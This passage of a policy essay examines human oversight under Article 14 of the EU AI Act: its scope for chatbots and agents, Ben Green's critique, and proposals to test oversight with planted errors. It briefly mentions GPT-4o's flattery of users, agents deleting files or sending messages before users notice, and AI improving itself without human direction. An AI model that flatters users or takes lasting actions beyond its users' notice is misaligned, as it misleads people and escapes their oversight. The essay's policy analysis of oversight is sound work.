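Guidance is also behind schedule. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summer 2026 review by the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission had consulted on draft guidance for incident reports but had not published the final version, due in August 2025. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft. Only five countries had formally notified the Commission of their single point of contact for the Act, and three more were awaiting final national decisions. Austria was in neither group, so Amina might have struggled to find out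 where to complain.

Some national bodies have already published their own guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, for example, has issued a guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. Such guides help companies prepare, but following one does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a recognised European standard does.

### General chatbots and agents

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk under Annex III depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude may therefore fall outside Article 14, however many people use it. The European Commission says in its published FAQ that AI agents are not a separate category, so an agent is high-risk only if it meets the same tests as other systems. An ordinary coding agent would not normally meet them. Article 14 therefore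 did not require Anthropic to show a regulator that auto mode protected users before making it the default.

The boundary is hard to enforce when people use a general assistant for a listed purpose. Suppose the hiring manager had no ranking software and pasted the 400 CVs into a chatbot. Under Article 25, if a company changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, the company takes on the provider's duties. The logistics company might then be responsible for the logs and oversight design of a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

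The amended article requires the original provider to help in such cases by supplying documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can probably avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of use, and the employer would then have obligations it has little means of meeting.

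Other duties do apply to general assistants. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems at any level of risk have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The Act also bans certain harmful forms of manipulation.

Companies that develop general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the amendment did not postpone them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. They must also evaluate the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", reduce those models' large-scale risks and protect them against theft or attack. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents to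 the AI Office, a part of the Commission, "without undue delay", but gives no number of days.

These duties make the developer responsible for large-scale dangers that a model may create. They do not provide users with a trained overseer or rejected applicants with an explanation. An episode like GPT-4o's flattery would be a reportable incident only if it led to serious harm.

The AI Office can now supervise many assistants directly, because the amendment gives it sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It can demand information, inspect premises, require access to a system and impose fines, and it can act on a complaint from the public. But it can enforce only the duties that apply to a system, and Article 14 would still not apply to these assistants.

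There are good reasons not to extend Article 14 to every chatbot. Nobody could review billions of conversations as they happen, and a user who asks for a recipe can oversee the chatbot well enough alone. But agents can delete files or send messages before the user notices. A reliable stop control and a readable log of actions would be useful for any agent that can do lasting damage, and neither would require a trained overseer for each user.

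### Ben Green's case against oversight laws

Some critics think laws that require human oversight can make matters worse. Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, because they cannot reliably tell when to accept an algorithm's advice and when to reject it.

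According to Green, the policies therefore legitimise systems that institutions should not use. An agency can answer concerns about an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. If harm follows, that person gets the blame, while the officials who chose the system and the company that sold it escape responsibility. In Amina's case, the employer could say that its manager had chosen the shortlist, even though the manager had never opened her application.

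Green proposes that institutions justify a system before using it. A government agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. The agency would bear the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence would count against the system.

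The experiments with physicians and coding agents support much of Green's first claim. The hotline workers in Allegheny County are an important exception, because they corrected many faulty scores using information that the tool lacked. The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong, but it is reasonable to doubt that they can in a particular setting until someone has tested it.

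Green's second claim, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, is harder to test because we would need to know which systems institutions would have rejected if they could not promise a human check.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft AI Act put little emphasis on what overseers must do. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to give overseers training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the law relies on oversight without evidence that it works.

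### The reply: specify oversight and test it

Others see the failures of oversight as a reason to define it better. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that regulators can check, and the Act covers some of them well. It gives overseers causal power by requiring that they be able to override or stop a system, and the provider's instructions improve their epistemic access. The Act does less for self-control, since knowing about automation bias does not keep a tired manager alert. It does almost nothing to ensure that she wants to catch unfair scores when her employer wants the job filled quickly.

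A provider could measure this by planting known errors, as Neely proposes. It could give typical hiring managers 50 applications with faulty transcripts, mixed in with ordinary ones, and count how many of the faulty ones they noticed. If they noticed only 10, the provider would have good reason to change the design. For example, the tool could withhold the score whenever the audio was poor and send the application to a person, so that Amina would not depend on a manager noticing the error.

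The Act already provides a legal basis for such tests. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, to find the best ways to reduce risk. Human oversight is one of those ways, so a technical standard could require providers to test it along with the software.

This would meet Green's demand for evidence but not for outside approval. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance with the Act. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, describe their oversight measures and notify the authority of the results. Most private employers are exempt from these duties. Green's proposal concerns governments, and requiring public approval for every company that buys hiring software would be impractical. An independent laboratory could instead test each product once for all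 its customers.

The tests would also need a pass mark. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but gives no figure. A provider could find that managers miss most of the planted errors, judge the risk acceptable anyway and put the tool on sale.

### Britain's proposal for an international agreement

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

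Burnham mainly worries that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, which differs greatly from ranking job applicants. But the proposal faces the same difficulty as Article 14, because governments that agree on the principle of human control would still have to decide what evidence shows that people have it, and who may check.
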